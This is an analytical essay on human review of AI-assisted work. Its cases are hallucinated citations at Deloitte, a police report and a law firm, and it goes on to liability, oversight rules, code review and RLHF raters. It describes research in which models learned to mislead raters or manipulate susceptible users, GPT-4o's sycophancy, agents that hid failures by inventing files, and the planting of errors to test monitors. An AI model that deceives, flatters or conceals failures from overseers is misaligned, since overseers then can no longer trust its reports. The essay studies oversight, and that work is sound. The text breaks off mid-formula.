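The errors came to light when an academic who studies welfare took them to a journalist. Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025) names Christopher Rudge as the person who identified them as hallucinations. Correspondence released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations shows that the journalist sent it a list on 22 August 2025, which included two books that the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford had never written. Five days later the journalist wrote to the department again about errors in the report's case citations.

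Deloitte paid for the errors as a firm. The department demanded a refund of the last instalment of the fee, A$97,587, which the Greens (2025) put at less than a quarter of the contract in a press release. The names of Deloitte's staff are blacked out in the released letters, so the public cannot tell who checked the citations or who approved the report. The department also complained that Deloitte had never told it that AI caused the errors, although Deloitte had assured the Finance Department that it had disclosed this to the department.

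The record suggests that Deloitte had the expertise to catch the invented books but didn't use it. Anyone can look up whether a book exists, and Deloitte had trained its staff to make that kind of check. Another of the journalist's complaints is harder to classify. Deloitte had cited a real article by Terry Carney, under a false title, to justify a design principle for the computer system, but according to the journalist, the article argued against "excessive restricted conditionality". A reviewer would have to read the article and understand welfare law to notice the mismatch. The model may have attached the wrong source to a sound sentence, or the writers may not have understood the source. It is unclear from the letters which happened.

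Deloitte then added a special review to find errors, directed by its chief risk officer. In September 2025 the firm sent a corrected report and said that the changes did not affect its findings. But the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had to replace that version with another corrected one in February 2026, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page, so the special review seems to have missed some errors.

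### A football match that never took place

In autumn 2025 West Midlands Police had to assess whether supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv could safely attend a match against Aston Villa in Birmingham. On 16 October a safety advisory group, which includes the city council, the police and others, advised that the supporters should get no tickets. After heavy public criticism, the group's chair asked the police to set out their intelligence in writing so that the group could reconsider on 24 October.

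Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, reported on the case to the home secretary in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026). He found that the silver commander, one of the senior officers planning the operation, prepared the police report with approval from the most senior level of the force. The police report listed a November 2023 match against West Ham as Maccabi Tel Aviv's most recent in Britain, but no such match took place. One interviewee told inspectors that the claim came from a search with Microsoft's AI tool Copilot and called it a hallucination.

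The chief constable, Craig Guildford, had told the inspectors and a parliamentary committee that the force had not used AI to prepare the report. He and a colleague blamed a Google search for the error, and he later apologised and corrected their evidence, according to Sky Sports' *Police chief apologises for erroneous Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban evidence*. The force's leaders therefore defended the report to MPs without knowing where one of its claims came from.

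Cooke does not record who first noticed that the match was invented. He describes how The Sunday Times obtained a police document, asked Dutch police about the document's account of an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam, and reported in November that they did not recognise parts of it. Cooke lists eight inaccuracies from the report, including the invented match, which is the only one he traces to AI. In another, the police wrote that Maccabi fans had thrown innocent members of the public into the river, but Dutch police told inspectors that the only person thrown into the water was a Maccabi supporter.

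The group had already given its advice on 16 October, after spoken briefings that did not mention the West Ham match, so the written report did not cause the original ban. Cooke still thinks the inaccuracies were in the commanders' minds when they recommended the ban. He concludes that confirmation bias influenced the force's assessment, which would also explain why nobody questioned a convenient piece of evidence. He warned that his views were preliminary and might change.

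The force had staff whose job was to validate intelligence, but the silver commander's report bypassed some of them. Cooke found that not all of the material went through the force's intelligence structure, and that the officer in charge of intelligence for the match played no part in preparing the report. The force didn't use the expertise it had, although checking a football result requires very little.

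The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, declared that she had no confidence in Guildford, and he resigned. Middle East Eye's *Muslim voices excluded* reports his resignation and complaints that Cooke's inquiry had neglected Birmingham's Muslims. His case is close to the opposite of a moral crumple zone, because the blame went to the person with the most control over the force rather than to whoever typed the question into Copilot. According to The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has 'no confidence' in police chief* (2026), Mahmood complained that he should have ensured more professional and thorough work, a criticism that covers much more than one AI error.

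### Forty corrections to a court filing

Sullivan & Cromwell is one of Wall Street's leading law firms, and OpenAI is among its clients. In April 2026 one of its partners, Andrew Dietderich, wrote to a federal bankruptcy judge in New York to apologise for a motion that contained AI hallucinations. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations' Letter* (2026) quotes the letter. The firm required two AI training modules, tracked who had completed them, and told its lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything". The team that prepared the motion had not followed the policy, and a separate citation review missed the false citations and other errors that people seem to have made by hand.

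The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the mistakes. Sullivan & Cromwell submitted about 40 corrections to the motion and related documents, some of them to quotations that do not appear in the cases cited. Dietderich apologised "on behalf of our entire team" (Carrier Management, 2026). The immediate effects were embarrassment for the firm and, according to Above the Law, a delay of a couple of weeks for liquidators trying to recover money for fraud victims.

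A firm of this kind very likely had someone who could look up a case and check a quotation against it. Both layers of review depended on someone doing dull work that another person might also do. Above the Law suspects that lawyers review a draft less strictly when AI has produced it, which is plausible, though the letter does not show it.

### Why outsiders found the errors

People outside the approval process exposed these errors. The academic knew the literature on welfare, the Dutch police had been at the match in Amsterdam, and Boies Schiller Flexner had a client who would benefit if it found faults. They had knowledge or motives that the people inside lacked, and none had reason to assume that somebody else had already checked.

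These cases are a biased sample. If a partner at Deloitte catches a citation to an invented book before the report goes to the client, newspapers don't report it, so the cases can't show how often internal review fails. They also can't show how many errors outsiders have missed. Australia's Finance Department asked Deloitte what it had done to check its other work for similar undetected errors, according to an article reposted on the blog amediadragon (2025).

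These cases are also weaker evidence for the fifth premise than they may seem. They show that layers of review can fail together, since several people approved false statements in each one. But the premise is about reviewers who lack the expertise to catch an error, and a careful reader without special knowledge could have caught most of the errors that became famous. An error that takes expertise to catch, such as a false failure rate for old pumps, would not have attracted a journalist. A direct test of the premise would pass planted errors through successive AI-reliant reviewers, and none of the experiments described here did that.

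Sidley's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a law firm's note on a court opinion, warns that staff who do not know a subject well enough can write prompts that leave out relevant context. The resulting errors can be less obvious than invented citations, and a reviewer who sees only the output may never learn what the prompt left out.

### Whether personal liability restores care

If people check less because no one in particular will be penalized for an error, employers and regulators could penalize a specific person. Le and Kunz say that people stay more alert when they know they will be accountable for the outcome. Courts are an unusually good place to see how this works in practice, because lawyers sign what they file, their opponents have good reason to look for mistakes, and judges can punish lawyers for making them.

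The first well-known punishment came in June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*. Two New York lawyers had filed a brief that cited at least six cases invented by ChatGPT. When the court questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database by the researcher Damien Charlotin. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on content invented by AI, plus a few where AI use was only alleged.

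The database held 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By November 2026 it held 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). But the number of new cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had counted 117 in the fourth quarter by 23 November, a pace that would bring the quarter's total to about 200.

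Some of the fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 for earlier years, but the database held only 690 cases in mid-December 2025. If he sorts cases by the date of the decision, he must have added a couple of hundred of the older ones later, and he could do the same for the recent quarters.

Neither the long rise in cases nor the recent fall shows whether fines work. Use of AI was also growing during the rise. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96 percent of summer associates, law students working at firms, said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80 percent a year earlier. Nobody counts the lawyers who read about *Mata* and checked their citations. Most of the cases also involve people representing themselves, who have no licence or professional reputation to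 lose, so the total is weak evidence of how professionals respond to liability. Charlotin attributes the recent fall mainly to better AI models and tools, and he does not think there are that many cases, all things considered.

In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a federal judge in New York imposed sanctions that ended the case because a lawyer had repeatedly filed false citations and failed to "learn from his mistakes", according to National Law Review's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation* (2026). Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that in October 2026, in what appears to be the same dispute, the judge ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the AI use. The threat of punishment evidently did not make this lawyer careful, but one case does not show how it affects the profession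 as a whole.

Penalties are often much smaller. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer who had to pay $1,000 and take a three-hour course, though the judge still granted part of the motion. Checking a long brief could take more than $1,000 of a lawyer's time. Damage to a lawyer's credibility may be a stronger deterrent than the fine, but only where the judge and the opponent will remember the error.

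When several lawyers sign a document, a court has to decide which of them to sanction for its errors. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct over one brief. The judge sanctioned two of them and spared the local counsel, who said he had received the filing at the last minute but accepted responsibility for it. Sparing someone who had little chance to check a brief seems fair, but it also gives the next local counsel less reason to refuse one that arrives too late to read.

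Liability can also lead people to correct less of an error than they should. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. He had reason to be careful with the correction, but he removed only the quotation marks, the easiest problem to see, and left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. The court ordered the lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, to pay $2,500 personally. It spared the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

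Besides punishing individuals, some judges have tried to change how firms work. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026) reports that a judge in Maine ordered a lawyer to take a course on AI and to create "clear procedures" at her firm. These could reduce diffusion of responsibility if they specify who must open each cited case. Sullivan & Cromwell's experience suggests that procedures alone are not enough.

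In the three-reviewer example, liability could at best raise the relaxed reviewers' catch rate from 20 percent back to 60, which would cut the share of errors that get through from 25.6 percent to 6.4. It would not directly fix a shared blind spot, because a reviewer who does not know that old pumps fail more often will still not know it when threatened with a fine. Making that reviewer personally liable comes close to creating a moral crumple zone.

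Liability might still help indirectly. A partner who knows they do not understand pumps, and who would have to pay for a bad forecast, has good reason to refuse to sign until an engineer has read it. But a partner who has read the model's fluent explanation and believes they understand it will sign in good faith, and may have retired by the time the pumps fail.

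## Oversight rules that presume a capable reviewer

A partner who signs a bad pump forecast in good faith may have followed all of the firm's rules. A named reviewer had the authority to reject the forecast and the time to read it, and the signature proves that the review took place. According to this argument, such oversight can fail without anyone noticing because it presumes a capable reviewer.

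The evidence supports only weaker versions of the argument's premises, so it shows that such oversight can fail, not that it will. The danger is greatest when a rule's records, such as a firm's count of approvals, would look much the same whether or not the reviewer was capable.

European law, American bank supervision, software engineering and the training of AI models all rely on human reviewers, but they differ in how thoroughly they check whether those reviewers are capable.

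### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act splits the duty of human oversight between the provider of a high-risk system and the deployer, the organization that uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

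These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, exam marking and credit scoring. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. A consultant's pump report drafted with a chatbot would normally fall outside these rules.

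The Act does not set a standard of competence. One of its recitals, the explanatory passages that precede the articles, says overseers need competence, "in particular an adequate level of AI literacy". That describes knowledge of AI more than knowledge of the field. A recruiter could understand how a ranking system works and its usual faults, yet be unable to tell that it has rejected an excellent welder. Older official guidance on European data protection law has a similar gap. It says human involvement in an automated decision must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, but it doesn't say how to establish that competence.

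Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications for ten jobs, and an AI system rejects 900 of them, including 60 from people who would have done the job well. A recruiter who knows the work rereads the rejections and reinstates 40 of the 60. At a second employer with the same applications and the same AI system, a recruiter with the same job title and AI training certificate reinstates five. Both employers fill their ten vacancies with decent people, and neither sees how the rejected applicants would have performed. If an inspector asks for proof of compliance, both can produce a named overseer, a training record and a log of overridden decisions.

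For one use, identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the Act normally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The second reviewer will not catch a false match if both people miss the same kind of error.

The word "competence" in Article 26 still has some legal force. A deployer that breaches the article risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. After a serious failure, an authority could ask why the employer thought its recruiter could judge welders. That gives employers a reason to check the recruiter's competence beforehand, but only if they expect failures to be discovered.

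### Whether oversight rules legitimize flawed systems

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, objects more fundamentally that people mostly cannot do what such rules require. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that variously restrict fully automated decisions, require officials to keep their discretion, or require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people follow bad algorithmic advice, override good advice, and struggle to tell the two apart.

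Green argues that if people cannot correct an algorithm's mistakes, a policy requiring them to do so provides only a false sense of security. An agency can then justify adopting a system that would be unacceptable on its own by pointing to the official who has the last word. He adds that the rule can also put that official in a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame when the system causes harm.

He proposes that agencies should first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would review that justification before the agency could go ahead. Under this proposal, the employer would have to show, before buying the system, that its recruiters can spot wrongly rejected applicants.

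In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Johann Laux responds to worries of this kind. He agrees that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives, and that the AI Act gives little guidance on making oversight effective. But he sees this as a reason to check on overseers, not to give up on oversight, and argues that institutions should be designed on the assumption that overseers may fail. Democracies already do this with officials, for example by making them give reasons and letting courts review their decisions.

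Imperfect oversight may still be better than none, but a human reviewer doesn't always help. The fully trained clinicians in the autism study usually rejected the software's wrong suggestions, while the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment made a good system's results worse. The effect depends on the person, the system and the task, and a general rule requiring a human reviewer does not specify any of them.

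Green's claim that people oversee algorithms badly has a good deal of experimental support, with exceptions for skilled reviewers. His claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because it would require showing that an agency adopted a flawed system only because a human would oversee it. An agency short of money and staff might have bought the system anyway.

### Effective challenge in banks

American bank supervisors called for a more demanding kind of review in 2011. Their guidance, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7, covers the statistical models that banks use to predict, for example, how many borrowers will default. An error in such a model can affect thousands of loans. The supervisors asked for *effective challenge*, which they defined as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limits and bring about changes.

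According to the guidance, effective challenge depends on competence, incentives and influence. Suppose a bank builds a model to predict loan defaults using data from five years of economic growth. A reviewer needs competence to notice that the data includes no recession. They need incentives to say so, which are weak if their bonus depends on launching the model on time. They also need enough influence to delay the launch when the head of lending objects. If any of these is missing, the bank launches the flawed model.

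The 2011 text describes a capable reviewer better than the AI Act does. It also called for a bank's internal auditors to assess the objectivity, competence and standing of the people who validated its models, and for the bank to compare predictions with actual results. If a model predicts that 2 percent of borrowers will default and 5 percent do, the bank learns that both the model and its review missed something, however well written the reviewer's report is.

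Even so, the arrangement could fail unnoticed. An auditor without expertise in statistics will probably judge validators by their qualifications and written reports, and a language model can now write the reports. It could produce a well-written list of the usual weaknesses of default models, perhaps including the missing recession. The validator who submits the list may not know which weakness matters for this bank, or what to ask when the developers say they have dealt with it. Comparing predictions with results would eventually expose the problem, but a default model built in good years may look accurate until the next recession.

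Three federal agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists it among several documents they withdrew, and notes that banks and their service providers had relied heavily on the old framework. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the three, says in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the new guidance contains no enforceable standards and that banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

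The idea of effective challenge seems to have survived in the FDIC's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which emphasizes "effective independent challenge", according to a short summary. But the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. It therefore covers a bank's model for predicting loan defaults but not the language model that drafts the validator's criticisms of it. The OCC says that the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI.

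The change has a reasonable defence. A bank can satisfy a detailed rule with detailed paperwork, and matching effort to risk, as the new text does, could free skilled validators to concentrate on the models that matter most. But the change also removes one outside reason to keep paying those validators. A bank that cuts its validation team saves money immediately, and its supervisor will not criticise it for departing from the guidance.

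### Senior sign-off on AI-assisted code

Software firms often rely on senior engineers to check code before it goes live. Amazon appears to have made this a formal rule for AI-assisted code in March 2026, after a series of outages on its shopping site. *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, published in the Financial Times, quoted an internal briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to the newspaper, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers would have to get any AI-assisted changes signed off by engineers senior to them.

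Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false, and that the Financial Times corrected some of its initial assertions. It also says that none of the recent incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools: an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the Financial Times, which had seen both versions of the document, as reporting that Amazon's staff deleted the reference to generative AI before the meeting.

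A third account may partly reconcile the other two. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers had to document each change in an approval tool and get two people to review it. If this applied to every change, whether a person or AI wrote it, Amazon could truthfully say that it had introduced no new requirement for engineers who use AI. The accounts still differ on how much AI contributed. NDTV links Amazon's AI assistant to an incident on 2 March that led to 120,000 lost orders, and says that a larger outage on 5 March followed a change that had bypassed the formal approval process.

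Whichever account is right, the rule that the Financial Times described is worth examining because other firms have adopted it. It requires review by a more senior engineer, which assumes that senior engineers are competent. That assumption is fair if the engineer was promoted for building and repairing similar systems, but weaker if the firm promoted them for code that a model wrote. The rule also depends on juniors admitting that they used AI, and those in a hurry now have a reason not to, because they would have to wait for a senior engineer.

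In the case of the outdated wiki, a senior engineer reviewing the change would have seen the code or the command, and perhaps a confident explanation of it. They would have caught the mistake only if they knew how the system currently worked or asked where the advice had come from, and fifteen years of experience with other systems might not have helped.

Sign-off rules also use up seniors' time. Suppose two seniors can spend a combined 20 hours a week on reviews, and their juniors submit 40 changes a week. Each change gets 30 minutes. If AI raises the number to 54, each gets 22 minutes, or some wait until the next week. The firm can easily count changes and approvals, but it will find it much harder to see what went unchecked in the shorter reviews.

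There is good evidence that the review load has grown. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) compares contributors before and after GitHub introduced its coding assistant, Copilot. The least active contributors submitted 17.7 percent more changes, while core contributors reviewed 6.5 percent more and made 19 percent fewer changes of their own. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study at a large multinational company, found that developers blamed the extra burden partly on authors who took too little care with their changes. Developers who used AI to help with reviews did not report less difficulty keeping up.

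In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 45 percent called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, as Kerner (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*. Only 26 percent were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones, and 47 percent said their organizations relied on AI agents to review code that the same agents had written. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

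But a heavier load does not necessarily make review worse. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of 655 software firms, with records from about 720,000 engineers. After firms adopted AI coding agents, the number of submitted changes rose by 35.7 percent and the time to approve each one rose by 56.1 percent. Reviewers wrote more comments on each change, and the researchers estimate that firms devoted 43.4 percent more labour to review. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly.

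These results count against the conclusion, at least for code. If reviewers were approving changes without checking them, approvals should have become faster and bugs more common. The typical firm seems instead to have moved people from writing code to checking it. People already familiar with the code did 82.8 percent of reviews, which is close to what the third premise requires of a capable reviewer. Woodruff, who had expected the opposite, adds that firms that pay for analytics software are probably better run than most, and that bug reports are a poor guide to serious outages. Faults in code also tend to show up sooner than faults in a pump forecast.

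The study also suggests why this may not last. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, software output rises by 57.8 percent by 2031 if review continues at its present pace, and by 341.4 percent if review speeds up as much as coding. Managers will want the larger increase. They can speed up review with smaller changes and better tests, or by approving more changes with less reading. Woodruff points out that a dashboard with only approval times doesn't show which of these is happening.

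A firm could instead limit the work to what its reviewers can check. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners, one of whom called generative AI "a genius junior engineer" that needs constant validation. They propose that trust in AI-assisted software depends on how well a firm matches its AI's authority to its safeguards, including human oversight and workforce skills. This hypothesis has not yet been tested quantitatively. It would imply that a sign-off rule suits a team with two senior engineers who know the payment system but does little for a team whose last such engineer left in January.

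### People who rate AI models

Human reviewers also help develop the models whose output others review. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a developer shows people two answers to the same question and asks which is better. The developer uses thousands of these choices to build a reward model, a program that predicts which answer people would choose, and then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers also use human ratings to compare finished models.

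The reward model gives each answer a score, and the standard formula links the scores to the raters' choices:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

Here *P* is the share of raters who prefer answer A to answer B, and *d* is A's score minus B's. The formula has no term for whether A is true. If 80 percent of raters prefer A, its score is about 1.4 higher than B's. If 40 percent prefer A, its score is about 0.4 lower, and training pushes the model towards B.

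Suppose raters compare two answers about how often old pumps fail. Answer A correctly says that the available studies do not cover old pumps, while answer B confidently says that 2 percent fail each year. Raters who know pumps choose A 80 percent of the time. Other raters choose it 40 percent of the time, because B is clearer and seems more helpful. If a fifth of the raters know pumps, A is chosen only 48 percent of the time overall, and a model trained on these choices learns to give the false figure. At least a quarter of the raters must know pumps for A to be chosen as often as B.

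A confident tone influences human raters. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that raters underestimated the number of factual errors in assertive answers. It also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, tested whether training models on human feedback misleads the people who rate their answers. Participants had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct, either before or after it had been trained this way. The tasks were questions about a long text and programming problems. Training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the questions and 18 on the programs.

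The result is now mainly of historical interest. The models were small even for 2024, and in 2025 Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported bugs in the code that had made the training unrealistic. When they corrected the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claim.

Other evidence is consistent with the original paper. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on approval from simulated users, some of whom would reward harmful or manipulative answers. The models learned to give such answers to those users and behave normally with the rest, even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened other signals that kept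 flattery in check. Some of its expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

Users noticed the flattery within days because it was obvious. A model that had learned to state failure rates too confidently would have drawn fewer complaints, since its users would have been satisfied.

Developers try to check their raters with entrance tests and questions whose answers they already know. These catch raters who are careless or know very little, but they can cover only errors that somebody has already recognised. They also may not reveal whether the rater or a language model is answering. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in 2023 that between 33 and 46 percent of the workers on a crowdsourcing platform had used a language model to summarise texts. In a later study, asking workers not to use one and making copying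 and pasting harder reduced such use by about half.

People recruited online also exaggerate their qualifications. Chandler and Paolacci showed in *Lie for a Dime* (2017) that some participants misrepresent themselves to get into paid studies, and that when few people qualify, impostors can make up most of the sample. Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2021) developed short tests of programming knowledge after finding that people without it were taking part in studies meant for programmers.

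None of these studies examined people who rate AI models, though a rater who cannot judge the answers and asks a model which is better is using AI output as cover. The closest evidence is a 2025 report by the magazine Inc., based on internal documents from Scale AI, which supplies training data. It described a programme meant to provide Google with expert contributors, in which unqualified people submitted poor work, some of it AI-generated. Scale AI disputed the story.

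### From weak oversight to weak training

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) examine AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task and submit some to a person for approval. They argue that overseeing an agent erodes the skills oversight requires, because the overseer practises the task less and spends long periods approving routine steps. They also connect this decline in skills to the training of models.

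A tired or deskilled overseer is more likely to approve a plan because its explanation reads well. If the developer counts that approval as a success and trains on it, the agent learns to produce confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim. These give the next overseer less reason to stop and think, and the cycle repeats. This can happen unintentionally whenever approval is easier to measure than whether someone scrutinised the plan and found it correct.

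Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", and the evidence for its links varies:

| Link | What researchers have measured | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI weakens overseers | Doctors found fewer growths without AI after it became routine, and programmers who used AI learned less | Studies that follow people who oversee agents |
| Weaker overseers approve more bad work | Less experienced radiologists and trainees accepted more wrong advice | Evidence from the same people as their skills decline |
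| Developers train on approval | OpenAI added users' ratings to GPT-4o's training | How much approval counts in today's training |
| Training on approval rewards persuasive errors | Models trained on simulated users' approval learned to manipulate some of them | Training on approval from overseers whose skill has declined |
| Persuasive output weakens oversight further | Little that tests this directly | A study of overseers and models over several rounds of training |

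The links also involve different people. The doctors who lost some of their skill did not train the AI they used, and developers can hire raters who have never overseen an agent. The loop closes only if developers learn from the approvals of users who are losing their skills, or if the experts they hire as raters have lost their own skills at work. In the pump example, a fall from 30 percent to 20 in the share of raters who know pumps would be enough to make the false figure the rewarded answer.

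One objection is that developers can avoid human judgment where a machine can check the result, for example by running a program's tests. Training on such results does not depend on a rater's mood or knowledge, so it breaks the loop for some tasks, provided the tests are good. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers also increasingly use AI systems in place of human raters. They see this as further weakening human feedback as a corrective, though an AI rater that knew how old pumps fail could give better feedback than a person who did not.

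Another objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks its user to authorise actions, often partway through a long plan. Authorising actions is harder, but that does not show that people cannot learn to do it, and the software firms in Chen and Stratton's data responded to AI-written code by reviewing it for longer.

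Agents may also learn which failures their overseers rarely notice. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents that could not complete a task hid this, for instance by inventing a file or replacing a source they could not reach. An overseer who didn't know the files well enough to object would approve the work. If developers train agents on those approvals, the approval rate will rise as the agents get better at hiding their failures, just as it would if they stopped failing.

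## Testing reviewers, and replacing them

An organization can test whether a high approval rate reflects good work or missed errors by planting known errors in the work its reviewers check. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes that organizations be required to test whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection to judge independently, instead of simply claiming to have a human in the loop.

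Planting errors can reveal the failures of oversight that, by the argument's conclusion, could otherwise go unnoticed, although it doesn't teach a reviewer about pumps. It also partly offsets the loss described in the second premise, because a record of errors caught is evidence of competence that a polished report no longer provides.

### Planted threats at airports

Security officers who inspect X-ray images of baggage almost never see a real bomb, so airports can't judge them by the bombs they miss. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, a system that adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-rays of 1 to 4 percent of bags. When an officer reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was planted. In the European Union, officers who catch too few planted threats must take extra training. The system may also keep officers alert, since people are more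 likely to miss things that rarely appear.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 officers at one airport over four years. They estimated how much of the variation in officers' scores came from real differences between them and how much from luck. With about 100 images per officer, real differences accounted for 70 percent of the variation, which is enough for comparing groups. Decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining, need at least 80 percent, which took an average of 214 images per officer. Reaching 90 percent took 481.

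They also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers who caught more of the planted images also caught more of the real items. But officers overall caught a smaller share of the real items, 79 percent, than of the planted images, so the scores are better for ranking officers than for estimating how many real threats get through.

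The scores also left out false alarms. An officer who reported every bag would have caught every planted threat.

### From baggage to reports and code

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) sets out a procedure for testing AI judges of scientific work that would also suit human reviewers. The tester establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified copy of the document, and then makes one known change to another copy. For the pump report, an engineer could verify a forecast based on a 6 percent failure rate, then change the rate to 2 percent and adjust the totals to match. Some reviewers should get the unaltered version so the firm can see who objects to everything.

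The procedure also compares a neutral request with an explicit request to look for errors. If a manager approves the altered report when asked whether it is ready to send, but finds the mistake when asked to look for errors, they know enough about pumps and were not checking. A manager who misses it both times probably lacks the knowledge. The first manager needs a reason or a reminder to check, and the second needs training or a colleague who knows pumps.

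In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues planted errors in code that an AI agent wrote for 36 Python programmers. In two of each programmer's six tasks, the code broke a less obvious requirement but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39 percent.

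Beginners fixed 17 percent of the defects and advanced programmers 57 percent, though the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This fits the third premise, that catching errors takes knowledge of the field. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of the cases where they missed a defect, so asking reviewers whether they are sure is a poor substitute for testing them.

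Participants saw their results after three tasks, and the share of defects they fixed rose from 28 percent in the first half to 51 percent in the second. Every participant got this feedback, so the rise may partly reflect practice. Any effect of seeing the agent make an obvious failure seems to have been brief. Participants fixed half of the hidden defects that came right after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

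AI companies already test their automated monitors this way. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report that their employer, the evaluation group Apollo Research, planted failures in records of AI agents' work to see what Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors missed. They know of no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag. They propose planting flaws throughout the agents' work and measuring how many get past both the monitors and the people. American regulators already require clinical laboratories to take a similar test, in which they process samples whose results the regulator knows and the laboratory does not.

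### What a score of 14 out of 20 means

Suppose the consulting firm plants 20 errors in reports that one manager reviews, and the manager catches 14, or 70 percent. The manager's true rate is the share they would catch over a very long run of similar errors. A standard formula for a 95 percent interval around the measured rate *p*, after *n* planted errors, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

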